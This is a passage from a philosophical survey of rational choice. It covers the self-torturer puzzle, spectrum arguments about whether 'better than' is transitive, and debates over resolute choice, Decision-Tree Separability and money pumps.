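The hardest case for this view is a single offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is already as bad as the pain at a dial setting where he would have stopped. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make his pain worse by an amount he can't notice, and he knows they will never offer another. It seems permissible for him to accept. But if some steps on the dial are not worth the money, they are not worth it when offered singly either, and Barry may have to refuse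 $100,000 to avoid a difference he can't feel. Elson's side can answer that avoiding a tiny lifelong increase in pain might be worth that much, though this is easier to believe of Quinn's $10,000 than of Barry's $100,000.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If every cigarette gives equal pleasure, the smoker faces the same trade-off each time, so standard theory seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking. They think someone could reasonably smoke a few and then quit. Hidden differences between cigarettes can't explain this, because the example makes them all alike.

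### A plan that binds

Quinn accepts the man's preferences and says he should plan where to stop and then keep to the plan, as a resolute chooser would. He can choose the stopping point by comparing only widely spaced settings, such as every fiftieth. Quinn writes that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still binds" (quoted in White 2015, *The Problem of Self-Torture*). The man knew all along that he would want to go past his stopping point, so that wish gives him no new reason to do so.

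Michael Bratman gives a different reason to keep to the plan. If the man broke it, he would continue all the way to 1,000 and regret having broken it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational man has every reason to expect to stop before then. If he planned to stop at 25 but stopped at 26, he would have more money and feel no different, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational.

Portmore tries to explain why the self-torturer should still stop where he planned. In his version, Quintin has resolved to stop at 50. Portmore grants that Quintin would be better off at 51, but says he could get there in only two ways. He could knock the dial by accident, which he can't choose to do, or he could reconsider his resolution because he wants another $10,000, which is the desire he made the resolution to resist. Portmore thinks reconsidering would be a bad response to Quintin's reasons,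 and argues that nobody can be required to do something they can do only by responding badly to their reasons.

Portmore admits that his main support for the rule against reconsidering is its intuitive appeal. He also grants that Quintin should take a pill that would make him advance to 51. So on his view, Quintin should arrange to do something that he should not decide to do. This will not persuade anyone who already doubts that the resolution matters.

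White's objection applies to every solution of this kind. Suppose two men make no plan, and both assume they will stop before the pain gets too bad. One stops in time, and the other goes on to step 1,000. Neither has broken a plan. We could criticise both for failing to make one, but the second man has clearly made a further mistake, and we can't explain that mistake with a theory about keeping plans.

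### No decisive moment

Tenenbaum and Raffman can criticise the second man without mentioning a plan. They say he has a "vague project", which is to live relatively free of pain. Writing a book is also a vague project. A writer who never works when she would rather read the newspaper will never finish her book, but on any particular afternoon she could read one more article and still finish it. The project therefore requires her to work often enough, and permits her to work now even though she would rather read.

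In the same way, the self-torturer's project requires him to stop somewhere and permits him to refuse the money at any late enough setting. His wish to make enough money keeps him from refusing too early. If he goes to 1,000, his choices as a whole are irrational, though no single choice need be. This also gives the right answer for Barry, who faces only one choice and so has no series of choices to limit.

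The example of an amnesiac supports them. This man forgets each advance, thinks an old injury causes his pain, and never expects another offer. He makes the same choices as the self-torturer but does not seem irrational, which suggests that the self-torturer's mistake depends on his knowing about the series.

The 2016 blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* questions whether people have such projects. It argues that a writer doesn't aim for a book that meets some vague standard of adequacy, because she would rather write a better book than a worse one. Similarly, the self-torturer wants less pain at every point on the dial. If that is right, each step's effect on him matters after all, and Elson's account becomes more attractive.

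White's more serious objection is that the theory does not explain when someone may use these permissions. Suppose a nuclear plant near your office starts leaking, and staying to work on an article would probably shorten your life considerably. You could just as easily write it at home later. Writing now serves a vague project, but you clearly shouldn't stay. The obvious explanation is that leaving does a lot for one of your projects, while writing at this moment makes no real difference to any. But by the same principle, the self-torturer should take the money every week, because the money helps him and one refusal makes no noticeable difference to his pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman need to explain why the principle applies to you and not to him.

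### A plan he never made

White's own solution is that the man may advance only if the step could have been part of a plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt at 0, whether or not he made one. White borrows Erik Carlson's rule that a reasonable plan stops at the highest setting the man prefers to every lower one. With the tidy preferences described above, that setting is 300, because at 301 he would rather be at 0.

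This makes returning to 0 count even though he can no longer do it, contrary to Decision-Tree Separability. White defends it with the example of a promise to buy milk on the way home. If the nearby shop closes early, you may be excused from a long walk to another. But if it closes while you are in the pub, you should make the walk, because going to the pub and then home without milk was never an acceptable plan. You have to answer for the whole evening, just as the self-torturer has to answer for going from 0 to 400 and not only from 399 to 400. The comparison is helpful, but nobody has a claim on the self-torturer the way the person you promised has a claim on you.

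The rule also works poorly for someone who has already gone too far. White accepts that once the self-torturer passes a reasonable stopping point, the plans he could have made at 0 may no longer determine what he should do, though plans he could have made later might. But if he slips to 301 and treats it as a new start, Carlson's rule allows him to go on to 601.

### What is wrong with 1,000?

Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, considers the usual statement of the puzzle "very misleading". In that version, the problem is that the self-torturer ends with something he likes less than what he started with. But if he stops at 300, he also ends with something he likes less than an available alternative, 301. In *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou argues that anyone who allows him to stop at 300 despite preferring 301 can't object to his ending at 1,000 merely because he prefers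 0.

Her own objection to setting 1,000 is that it is terrible. People compare options and also sort them into categories such as "good", "okay" and "terrible", and she argues that a rational agent must take these judgements into account too. Unless something unexpected happens, a series of choices should not leave you in a worse category than you could have reached. The boundaries are vague, so no single advance takes him from a clearly good setting to one that is clearly only okay. The requirement therefore has to apply to the whole series.

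Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, replies that preferences alone can exclude setting 1,000 if we apply them to the whole series. She uses the rule that allowed three of the gardener's four plans. It excludes an option if the agent prefers some rival to that option and to everything that option beats. With the tidy preferences, setting 1,000 beats only settings 700 to 999. The man prefers setting 100 to all of these and to setting 1,000, so the rule excludes setting 1,000.

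But the same rule allows him to stop at 600, although he would rather be at 0. The rule would exclude 600 only if he preferred some setting both to 600 and to everything 600 beats. The settings below 300 that he prefers to 600 all lose to 300, and those from 601 to 900 all lose to 901, but 600 beats both 300 and 901. If he considers 600 a poor result and 200 a good one, Andreou's requirement excludes 600. So categories can still exclude a setting that Thoma's rule allows, at least for a man with these preferences.

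Thoma's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people can put things in the wrong category by their own standards, just as they can form mistaken preferences. Someone might call one option "great" and another only "good", though the second is better in one respect and worse in none. Thoma concludes that categorisations and preferences are both fallible summaries of what the person cares about, which for the self-torturer means money and pain. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, adds that anyone who gives up standard choice theory must explain what rationality is instead.

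### Stopping at 300

Suppose the man planned to stop at 300 and is now there. He prefers 301 to 300, and would feel no difference between them. If his preferences are as tidy as the ones above, he still has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on his plan. For any two settings i and j, with i lower than j, White has him ask whether the extra pain at j is worth $10,000 × (j − i). Going from 300 to 301 brings $10,000 for no noticeable extra pain, but he would rather be at 0 than have the pain of 301 and $3,010,000. Since 301 is the lowest setting he likes less than 0, stopping at 300 is not arbitrary.

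Quinn's self-torturer has no such sharp boundary. He can't identify a first setting that he likes less than 0. If he considers only every fiftieth setting, he may pick 300 because he prefers it to all the earlier ones but clearly likes 350 less than some of them. If he had counted in fifties from 25, he might have picked 325. MacIntosh would let him choose at random within a safe region with vague edges. The exact setting he chooses is arbitrary, but he has a reason to stop somewhere in that region.

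At 300, the plan may be all that distinguishes this setting from the next. Tenenbaum and Raffman are right that he would do himself no harm by going to 301 and stopping there. But if he goes on because one more setting feels no different, he will have the same reason to go on at 301 and at every setting after that. If he instead decides to go on to 310 because he needs another $100,000 for a house, he will no longer have that reason once he gets there.

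Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that people often stop in time without any method, as when someone browsing the web gets back to an important memo with enough time to finish it. A deadline helps the memo writer, because the remaining time keeps shrinking. The self-torturer has no deadline, but he can use the weekly trial to compare his current setting with 0 or 100, where the difference is noticeable, and stop once the money no longer seems clearly worth the pain. He may stop a few settings too early or too late, but he would then lose only tens of thousands of dollars or suffer a barely noticeable amount of extra pain.

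## Spectrum arguments that "better than" can run in a circle

Some philosophers use long series like the self-torturer's to argue that "better than", and not only preference, can run in a circle, so that each outcome is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

The gardener's preferences run in a circle, and we can ask whether they should. If position A really were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, her preferences would be correct. She would still lose her three hours, but we couldn't attribute the loss to a mistaken preference.

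Nebel (2017), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, reports the philosopher Larry Temkin's suggestion that one outcome is better than another if and only if we would have most reason to prefer it. On this view, if "better than" ran in a circle, we would have most reason to prefer in a circle too. But Andreou argues in *Better than* (2019) that even if rational preferences can be cyclic, we can go on assuming that "better than" is not.

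### From torture to an ache

Rachels (1998) and Temkin (1996; *Rethinking the Good*, 2012) developed the best-known cases, which Temkin calls spectrum arguments. Suppose someone faces a year of torture, with pain at intensity 100. We can change this to two years at intensity 95, then four years at 90.25, and so on, cutting the intensity by 5% and doubling the duration each time.

| Step | Intensity | Years | Intensity × years |
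|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 2 | 190 |
| 2 | 90.25 | 4 | 361 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 1,024 | about 61,300 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 8.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.5 × 10²⁹ |

To keep everything else equal, Nebel assumes that all the lives are equally long and that the person might spend the rest of each one unconscious. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A hundred steps lead from torture to a faint ache, and each step changes the intensity only slightly.
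2. Each step makes things worse, because twice as much time in pain more than offsets a 5% cut in intensity.
3. "Worse than" is transitive: if X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.
4. So the ache is worse than the torture.

Many people find the conclusion incredible because they think no length of faint ache could be worse than a year of torture. If they are right, one of the first three claims is false. Rachels rejects the third. Temkin is more cautious. *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (Pummer 2017) quotes him as saying that these beliefs can't all be true and that he is loath to give up any of them.

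Someone who doubts that doubling the duration is enough can choose a larger multiple. Rachels's series, which *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes, multiplies the duration by 100 each time and reaches 10⁵⁰ years. But the cuts in intensity must not shrink too fast. If the intensity went from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, halving the cut each time, it would never fall below 50 or reach an ache. Cuts of 5% avoid this. Pummer also requires each difference to be just perceptible, whereas the self-torturer can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings.

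### The walk back up

Suppose the person starts by facing the ache. She can halve its duration by accepting slightly more intense pain, and she can do this a hundred times. If the second claim is true, every change is an improvement. Yet after the hundredth change she faces a year of torture, which is worse than the ache.

If she could then return to the ache by accepting one extra hour of it, she would be right to do so, but she would end up with the ache she started with plus an hour. She would have pumped herself even though every preference she acted on was correct.

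Critics of circular betterness can also imagine 101 people who each face a different pain from the series. Suppose we move everyone one step back up the series and give the ache to the person who was facing torture. If the circle is real, this change is better for everyone, yet the same people still face the same 101 pains, only swapped among them. After 101 such moves, each person faces her original pain again, although every move was better for her. Anyone who accepts the circle must say either that a change can be better for everyone without being an improvement, or that it matters which of these people suffers which pain.

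### One number for each pain

Measuring pain as intensity multiplied by duration removes the circle. Each step multiplies the total by 1.9, so the total is higher after a hundred steps than at the start. On this measure the ache is worse than the torture, and moving back from the ache to the torture makes things better.

The drawback is that 169 years of the ache would be as bad as a year of torture. The ache over its full duration would be as bad as 7.5 × 10²⁷ years of torture.

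A measure that gives more weight to intensity is easier to accept. If we raise the intensity to the thirteenth power before multiplying by the duration, each step still makes things worse, by nearly 3%. But the ache now has to last about 9 × 10²⁸ years to match the torture, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

Pummer cites several philosophers, including John Broome and Michael Huemer, who think our intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable. Temkin disagrees. But the steeper measure makes the vast ache easier to accept, because nobody can imagine 9 × 10²⁸ years.

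### When a small difference decides

Someone who still thinks the torture is worse can keep transitivity by denying that every step makes things worse. Perhaps each extra year of pain matters less than the one before. For example, we could measure badness by multiplying the intensity by d/(d + 10), where d is the number of years. The torture's badness is then about 9 and the ache's is less than 1. On this measure, the first seven steps make things worse and the rest make them better.

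But on this measure, 256 years at intensity 66 would be worse than any number of years at intensity 63. Pummer objects to all measures of this kind by comparing two deals that depend on a coin flip. In the first deal, you die at once if the coin lands heads, and endure a very long pain and then die if it lands tails. The second deal adds a candy bar before you die on heads, but makes the pain on tails vastly longer. If extra years of pain eventually count for almost nothing, the candy bar can make the second deal better, however much longer the pain lasts.

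Another possibility is a sharp threshold. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, describes the common intuition that no amount of mild discomfort can be worse than extreme suffering. Suppose the threshold is at intensity 50, so that a year of any pain above it is worse than any amount of pain below it. The series crosses it at step 14, when the intensity falls from 51.3 to 48.8. Someone moving back up the series would know to stop there, but she would have to choose a trillion years at 48.8 over one year at 51.3 to avoid a difference in intensity she could barely feel.

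Pummer calls both views hypersensitive to intensity, and argues that giving up transitivity doesn't help much. We can compare each intensity with the original year of torture instead of with its neighbour:

1. Some number of years at intensity 100 would be worse than that year. Two years would be.
2. If some number of years at one intensity would be worse than that year, so would some larger number at an intensity 5% lower.
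3. So some number of years of the ache would be worse than the year of torture.

This argument doesn't assume transitivity, because every comparison is with the same year. Someone who believes in the circle has to reject the second claim. But they would then be treating a 5% cut in intensity as decisive here, after treating it as easy to outweigh when comparing neighbours.

Temkin could appeal to his Essentially Comparative View, which allows the importance of a factor to depend on what we are comparing. Duration might settle the comparison between neighbours, and intensity the one between torture and the ache. Pummer replies that Temkin still finds transitivity plausible despite this view, so we can still find the second claim plausible too. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that the view gives very limited support to intransitivity.

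Pummer concludes that the spectrum argument is at most a weak reason to reject transitivity. He concedes that anyone who keeps transitivity must accept something very counterintuitive. But his second argument is a serious problem for Rachels, because it reaches the same incredible conclusion without relying on the principle Rachels wanted to blame.

### Neighbours that resist ranking

The threshold would be less arbitrary if some neighbouring pains, like the graduate's two careers, had no ranking between them. The chain of worsening from the torture to the ache would then be broken.

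However, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, argue that this reply requires an especially acute failure of comparison, which they call radical incommensurability. Suppose the pains can last as long as we like. If extending the milder of two neighbouring pains for long enough always made it worse than the other, transitivity would still imply that a long enough ache is worse than the torture. To avoid that conclusion, there must be a step where no extension is enough. Law and music remained incommensurable for the graduate after a pay cut of $1,000, but the two pains at this step would have to remain incommensurable however much longer the milder one lasted, even at a trillion times its original length.

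We also need to explain why each step seems to make things worse. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) discuss a similar series of populations, each of which seems better than the one before. They suggest that some are only "almost better", a relation that isn't transitive.

Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, offers an explanation based on vagueness. Suppose there are a hundred equally good ways to make "worse" precise, and each puts the break in the series at a different step. The claim that step 40 makes things worse is then true on 99 of them, so it is natural to believe, but the claim that all hundred steps make things worse is true on none.

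Derek Parfit and Rachels objected that spectrum arguments differ from the puzzle about heaps, because each step in a spectrum seems to make a difference, while removing one grain seems to make none. Thomas answers with a spectrum that clearly depends on vagueness. In it, one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and contains more pleasure in total. If we keep making an ecstatic pleasure slightly weaker and twice as long, each version seems to outdo the one before. Yet the final, barely noticeable pleasure can't outdo the first, because it isn't ecstatic. The problem comes from the vagueness of "ecstatic", even though each step seems to make a difference.

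This shows that vagueness can produce a spectrum, though "worse" may not work like "outdoes". Handfield and Rabinowicz's objection also applies here. At some step, it must remain unsettled which pain is worse, no matter how long the milder one lasts.

### Adding pleasure

Nebel objects to the circle using a series of lives that mix pains with pleasures. The first life has a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. The last has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain. Each step from the first life to the last makes the pleasure slightly stronger and half as long, and the pain slightly weaker and twice as long.

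Each life seems worse than the one before. But people who think that no mild pain can match torture, and no mild pleasure can match ecstasy, will call the first life bad and the last one good. Nebel needs only the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. The first life is bad and the second is worse, so the second is bad, and repeating this argument shows that the last life is bad too.

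Someone who believes in the circle must therefore deny that principle or say that none of these lives is good or bad. Temkin questions similar principles. He suggests that one head could be hairier than a hairy head and yet not count as hairy, because it has a large bald spot. Nebel replies that the amount of hair should affect both whether a head is hairy and which head is hairier. He also cannot imagine wanting one thing, preferring a second, and yet not wanting the second.

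The example is also awkward for incomparability. Nebel thinks that if one life is bad and another comparable life isn't, the bad one is worse. So if the second life is worse than the first or unranked against it, it must still be bad, and the argument still works. He tentatively favours treating the puzzle as one of vagueness.

### Why each step looks worse

Voorhoeve, in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, suggests that the circle comes from how people compare pains. When two options are very similar in one respect and very different in another, people tend to ignore the similarity and decide by the difference. Neighbouring pains have nearly the same intensity, so people judge them by duration. The torture and the ache differ enormously in both respects, so this rule doesn't settle the comparison, and people may decide mainly by intensity instead. Their judgments can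 then form a circle even if the outcomes themselves have a consistent ranking.

Voorhoeve concludes that we should be suspicious of these preferences. That seems right, since ignoring a small difference a hundred times amounts to ignoring nearly all the intensity. But his explanation doesn't identify which step people misjudge. Most people would still call two years at intensity 95 worse than one year at 100 after thinking carefully about both. It is much harder to believe that they are wrong at step 1 than that they are wrong somewhere among the hundred steps.

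### Is the danger evidence?

If "better than" runs in a circle, every option in the circle is worse than some other option. Nebel calls this worry a "deliberative crisis", because we could no longer use judgements about what is better to decide what to choose.

One could try to use this to argue against circular betterness. If Gustafsson is right, rationality forbids cyclic preferences. If Temkin is right about what "better" means, circular betterness would give us most reason to have them. So if we can't have most reason to be irrational, betterness can't be circular. But someone convinced by the spectrum can argue instead that the preferences are correct, so one of Gustafsson's premises must be false. Pummer, who defends transitivity, doesn't think arguments from sure losses support it.

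Horta, in *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology*, points out that we can identify a best option overall in several ways, none of which depends on whether we accept transitivity. He thinks this weakens the challenge to transitivity. Temkin, in *Reply to Horta*, questions whether rejecting transitivity is pointless merely because the predicament remains. He has a point, since a claim about value can be true even if it makes choices no easier, or makes them harder.

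Nobody will face 2¹⁰⁰ years of pain, but a similar series can vary the number of people in pain instead of the duration. If each step doubles the number of people and cuts the intensity by 10%, 33 steps lead from one person at intensity 100 to about 8.6 billion people at intensity 3, roughly everyone alive. Yeoh (2025), in *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, argues that Temkin's cases threaten attempts to use a single scale of welfare to rank all possible futures, in which the number of people could be much larger.

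The danger can also arise without a circle, which is another reason not to treat it as evidence. Suppose transitivity holds, but two neighbouring pains somewhere in the series have no ranking. For someone moving back up the series from the ache, every step is an improvement except the one between those two pains, where she may choose either. She can still end up with the torture, which is worse than the ache. She is in a position like that of the graduate who passed up the better law post.

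If two neighboring options can't be ranked, she can protect herself by moving only when the next option is better. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (2013) discusses this policy, under the name "status quo maintenance", as a way to avoid bad choices among goods that we can't rank. She would stop at the unranked pair, with something better than the ache she started with. If "better than" really runs in a circle, the same policy would take her all the way to the torture, because every step is better than the last, and she could avoid the torture only by turning down a real improvement.

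## Keeping to a plan: resolute choice

The gardener spends an hour in winter fixing the bed in place at A because she expects to move it later if she doesn't. She could save that hour if she decided in winter to leave the bed alone all year and could rely on herself to do so. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

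According to Rabinowicz, a resolute chooser considers the outcomes of all the plans available at the start, picks an outcome worth choosing from the whole set, and then carries out a plan that leads to it. Like the naive gardener, she may aim for A, B or C with no time lost. Suppose she picks A, and so plans to do nothing in any season.

Keeping to the plan in spring is easier than it looks, because if she trusts herself to leave the bed alone in autumn too, leaving it in spring gets her A, which she prefers to B. Autumn is harder, because she can then move the bed to C for free, and she prefers C to A. If she expects to move it then, she is back to the reasoning that led her to spend the hour in winter.

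Resolute choice works only if some outcome is worth choosing from the whole set. Rabinowicz points out that an agent whose preferences form a vicious cycle has no such outcome, and so has none to plan for. McClennen avoids the problem by assuming that every set of options contains one the agent could justify choosing.

McClennen believed that agents could avoid money pumps by looking ahead, and he recommended resolute choice partly because sophisticated choosers lose out in other ways. Money pumps that work against sophisticated choosers came later, and they strengthen his case.

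### Why resolve conflicts with Separability

Under Decision-Tree Separability, what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Suppose a neighbour with the gardener's preferences moves in in October, having made no plan, and finds an identical bed at A that she can move to C. The two now have the same options as well as the same preferences, so under Separability the same choice is rational for both. If rationality requires the gardener to leave her bed alone because of what she decided in winter, while the neighbour ought to move hers, Separability is false.

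Someone who accepts Separability can agree that the gardener's resolve saved her an hour, but has to say that she acts irrationally in autumn.

This assumes that adopting a plan doesn't change her preferences, her options or what the outcomes are. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of resolve, and some of them change one of these things. The Conservative Approach, which protected the graduate, doesn't help the gardener. The other five explain her behaviour in autumn as follows:

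| Approach | Why she doesn't move the bed to C |
|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | She prefers C to A, but follows her plan anyway |
| Revision | Adopting the plan has made her prefer A to C |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan has left her unable to move the bed |
| Second-Order | She prefers C to A, but she also has a preference for being steadfast and acts on it |
| Fine-Grained | She prefers "A, with my plan kept" to "C, with my plan broken" |

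### Acting against a preference

Gustafsson's objection to the Counter-Preferential Approach is that the gardener's preference already takes account of everything she cares about. If she still prefers C, she has no remaining reason to choose A.

A defender of resolute choice can answer that the plan serves the agent's ends. It gets her A, and without it she would have ended up with A and lost an hour. Gustafsson agrees that this is a good reason to adopt the plan in winter. But by autumn the alternative to keeping the plan is C, which she prefers to A.

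The best reply is that, over the whole year, the resolute gardener has the bed in the same place as the sophisticated one in every season and also has an extra hour, so it seems strange to call her the irrational one. But this shows only that it is good to be the kind of person who keeps such plans. It doesn't give her a reason to keep to the plan in autumn, because by then she has the extra hour whether or not she moves the bed.

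She would have a reason if she faced the same problem every year. George Ainslie, who writes about self-control, compares a person's resolutions to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. The other players are the person's later selves. Suppose the gardener plants a new bed at A every winter and treats her choice this autumn as a test of whether she will keep next year's plan. If she moves the bed to C, she may not trust herself next winter and may have to spend an hour fixing the bed in place.

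Even under Separability, she can count next winter's hour, because it still lies ahead of her. But if it matters enough to keep her from moving the bed, she is no longer acting against her preference. The reply also doesn't help someone who faces the problem only once.

### Changing the preference, or losing the option

According to Rabinowicz, McClennen's own explanation was that adopting a plan changes how the agent later judges her options. Under this Revision Approach, the gardener has no temptation to resist, because by autumn she prefers A.

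Gustafsson replies that if an agent must change her preferences to avoid the loss, there was probably something wrong with the original ones. He therefore isn't worried by evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly. If they stop because they have revised their preferences, they seem to have recognized the problem that money-pump arguments are meant to expose.

This reply is fair, but the change could be small. The gardener could come to prefer A to C for this bed this year and still prefer C to A in all other cases. She would then avoid the loss without giving up her cyclic preferences in general.

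Gustafsson has a second objection. If the agent can change her preferences by adopting a plan, then in winter she has an option that was missing from the original decision tree. We can add that option to the tree and suppose that it takes her two hours of reflection to stop wanting C. Spending one hour fixing the bed is then the better option, and she is back in the original problem.

Rabinowicz rejects a similar objection, that choosing a plan and following it should count as a single extra move at the start. He writes that a resolute agent "is not a robot" and can still depart from the plan at each new node. This is a good defence if resolve is something she has to exercise again in spring and autumn. It is less helpful if her preferences change all at once in winter, since that does look like an extra move.

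The same problem is clearer in the Constraint Approach. If adopting the plan made her unable to move the bed, she could fix it at A without losing any time, whereas in the original tree, her only way to fix it took an hour. Gustafsson also finds the approach implausible as an account of ability. People who have made a plan normally feel that they could still break it, even when they keep it.

A defender could say that some people can easily remove an option, for instance by lending their only spade to a friend until spring. That would save the gardener's hour, but she would be binding herself and so wouldn't need resolve.

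### Wanting to be steadfast

Under the Second-Order Approach, the gardener still prefers C to A, but she also has a preference about her preferences. She wants to be someone who keeps to her plans, and in autumn she acts on this wish.

*Resolution and Resolve* (2023) questions whether the wish to be steadfast would be strong enough to overcome temptation. Temptation makes the reasons for giving in very vivid, so a person's separate reasons for wanting to be steadfast may not outweigh them.

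Gustafsson objects instead that if the agent cares about being steadfast, this concern should already be part of her overall preferences, which are the ones expected utility theory is about. Her defender can accept the point and take the Fine-Grained Approach, on which she prefers, overall, keeping the plan and having A to breaking it and having C.

This version is the hardest to dismiss, because people often care how they came by something. The economist Mark Machina gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Once Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat, even though she was indifferent between the same two options before the toss.

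Gustafsson accepts that her preference may be rational, but explains it by a difference between the outcomes. A rational person can care whether Abigail gets the treat fairly or unfairly. He denies that the gardener can care about her plan in the same way. Her reasons for adopting it no longer apply in autumn, and having once decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. If we describe the outcomes without mentioning the plan, even in winter she would have preferred her autumn self to choose C over A.

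I think this is too strict. Some people take pride in doing what they have decided to do, and this seems no odder than enjoying digging for its own sake. But a gardener who values her plans this way escapes the pump because her preferences differ from the ones it was built for. She prefers "A, with my plan kept" to "C, with my plan broken", so her preferences over the full outcomes needn't run in a circle. Her example doesn't show how a gardener who doesn't care about keeping plans could escape the pump.

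### How finely may we describe outcomes?

In discussing the Upfront Money Pump, Gustafsson treated two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. Without that limit, we could explain away even the gardener's first loss. Suppose she moves her bed three times, ends up where she started and is annoyed about her three lost hours. We could describe the result as "A, after trying the other two positions" and say that she preferred this to A undisturbed. On that description she has lost nothing, and the same kind of redescription would excuse any other series of choices.

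He calls the limit the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. It might be harmless to leave out the colour of the gardener's gloves on the day she moved the bed, but we have to include whether a child got a treat fairly.

The principle stops the trick, but it makes the argument depend on what a rational person may care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from purely formal decision theory, which doesn't restrict preferences in this way. His case against resolve therefore rests partly on a judgement about whether keeping a plan can matter for its own sake, and someone who judges differently hasn't made a logical mistake.

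The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* gives a case where a finer description is clearly right. Someone who keeps paying to travel from one city to the next and back to the first may seem to be losing money because her preferences are cyclic, when in fact she wants the journey itself. The annoyed gardener can't use this defence, because she wanted a flower bed and would rather have had her afternoon free.

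*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a similar argument about gambles. Agents whose attitudes to risk violate expected utility theory can end up badly off by their own standards in some series of choices. But the paper argues that if those attitudes are part of what the agents ultimately want, this doesn't show that they are irrational.

### The sunk-cost charge

A sunk cost is one you can no longer recover. If you have paid for a concert and wake up with a fever, the price of the ticket is no reason to go, because staying at home costs you nothing more. Gustafsson says that some resolute choosers make the same kind of mistake as someone who goes to the concert because they paid for the ticket.

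Gustafsson's clearest example is the last trade in the standard pump. The coffee drinker holds B and can swap it for A−, which she prefers. A resolute chooser might refuse because she once had A for free and doesn't want to become a money pump. Gustafsson replies that the chance to have A for free is gone, and asks why she should care about it now. He thinks paying for something is irrational when you could keep it for free, but may be sensible once that option is gone.

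That seems right about the last trade. If the coffee drinker turns down A−, she is left with a cup she likes less and doesn't get the free A back.

The gardener's year is different because in winter she hasn't lost anything yet and the bed is still at A. She can refuse simply because she objects to spending an hour on what she already has. Gustafsson replies that once she has refused, she can no longer be pumped, so a preference against being pumped won't affect what she does in spring or autumn. She will move the bed in spring and end up with B. Since she can't rationally end up with A for free, she should treat that possibility as already lost.

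This is a good answer to someone who only wants to avoid being pumped, but not to someone who wants to keep her plan, because that wish still applies in autumn. If the wish is strong enough, she will leave the bed at A, so she has no reason in winter to treat A as lost. Gustafsson then has to rely on his other claim, that a past decision is not in itself worth honouring. That claim isn't about sunk costs, because in autumn the bed is still at A and she isn't trying to recover anything.

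### Does Separability assume an agent without memory?

Critics of Separability make the opposite charge, that it treats the agent as if she had no past. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues that an agent who can't remember the past and plan accordingly can't choose rationally at all. Schick suggested that Mr. S. might notice what was happening and stop trading. Piper points out that this works only if noticing the pattern makes him resolve to stop and he keeps that resolution, so Schick's reply already depends on something like McClennen's.

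Strictly, the charge is unfair, because Separability only stops an agent from treating a lost option or a past decision as a reason in its own right. The gardener can still take into account her memory that C flooded last October. A critic can fairly object to the restriction, but has to explain what would justify lifting it.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* offers one explanation, based on the idea of an "updateless" agent. Roughly, such an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned where it was, rather than choosing what is best from where it now stands. The post claims that an agent can do well in some decision problems only by rejecting Separability in this way. In the gardener's case, the policy "fix the bed at A for an hour" looks bad from the start, because "leave it alone" gives her the same bed and more time. This again shows that resolve would benefit her,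 but it doesn't show why she should act on her winter view in autumn, when she prefers C.

### Resolve as an ability

Rabinowicz accepts that resolve would protect the gardener but denies that rationality requires it. In his view, the rational choice for her at a node depends on her beliefs and values at that time. She should consider whether she can control her later choices, just as she should consider her physical strength before planning to move a heavy pot. A lack of self-control limits which plans she can carry out, but it does not make her present choice irrational.

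Rabinowicz compares a person's earlier and later selves to a couple who own things jointly but make decisions separately. The couple would do better if they coordinated, but we don't call the wife irrational because she can't control her husband.

The comparison isn't perfect, since the gardener in winter has far more influence over herself in autumn than most people have over their spouses. Rabinowicz agrees that people need some integration over time to make plans, but thinks they don't need much. Thoma notes that many decision theorists accept "time-slice rationality", the view that every requirement of rationality applies at a single moment. Anyone who accepts this view must agree with Rabinowicz that resolve can be useful but is never required.

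His own proposal is called wise choice. The agent first works out which plans she would actually carry out if she adopted them, and then picks the best outcome that those plans can give her. For the gardener, the result depends on how much self-control she has:

- If she would keep a plan to leave the bed alone all year, she can adopt it and have A for free.
- If her resolutions never last until spring, she can't rely on any plan that she would then want to break. Her real choice is between A with an hour lost and B, so she pays the hour, as a sophisticated chooser would.

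Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, explains how wise choice differs from sophisticated and resolute choice. A wise chooser reasons backward, as a sophisticated chooser does, but lets her earlier plans affect what it is rational to do later. She therefore rejects Separability. She also rejects the assumption behind resolute choice that the solution is the same whether she decides everything at once or step by step.

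Rabinowicz also concludes that we can turn wise choice back into sophisticated choice by describing the agent's problem differently, but that doing so has drawbacks and limits.

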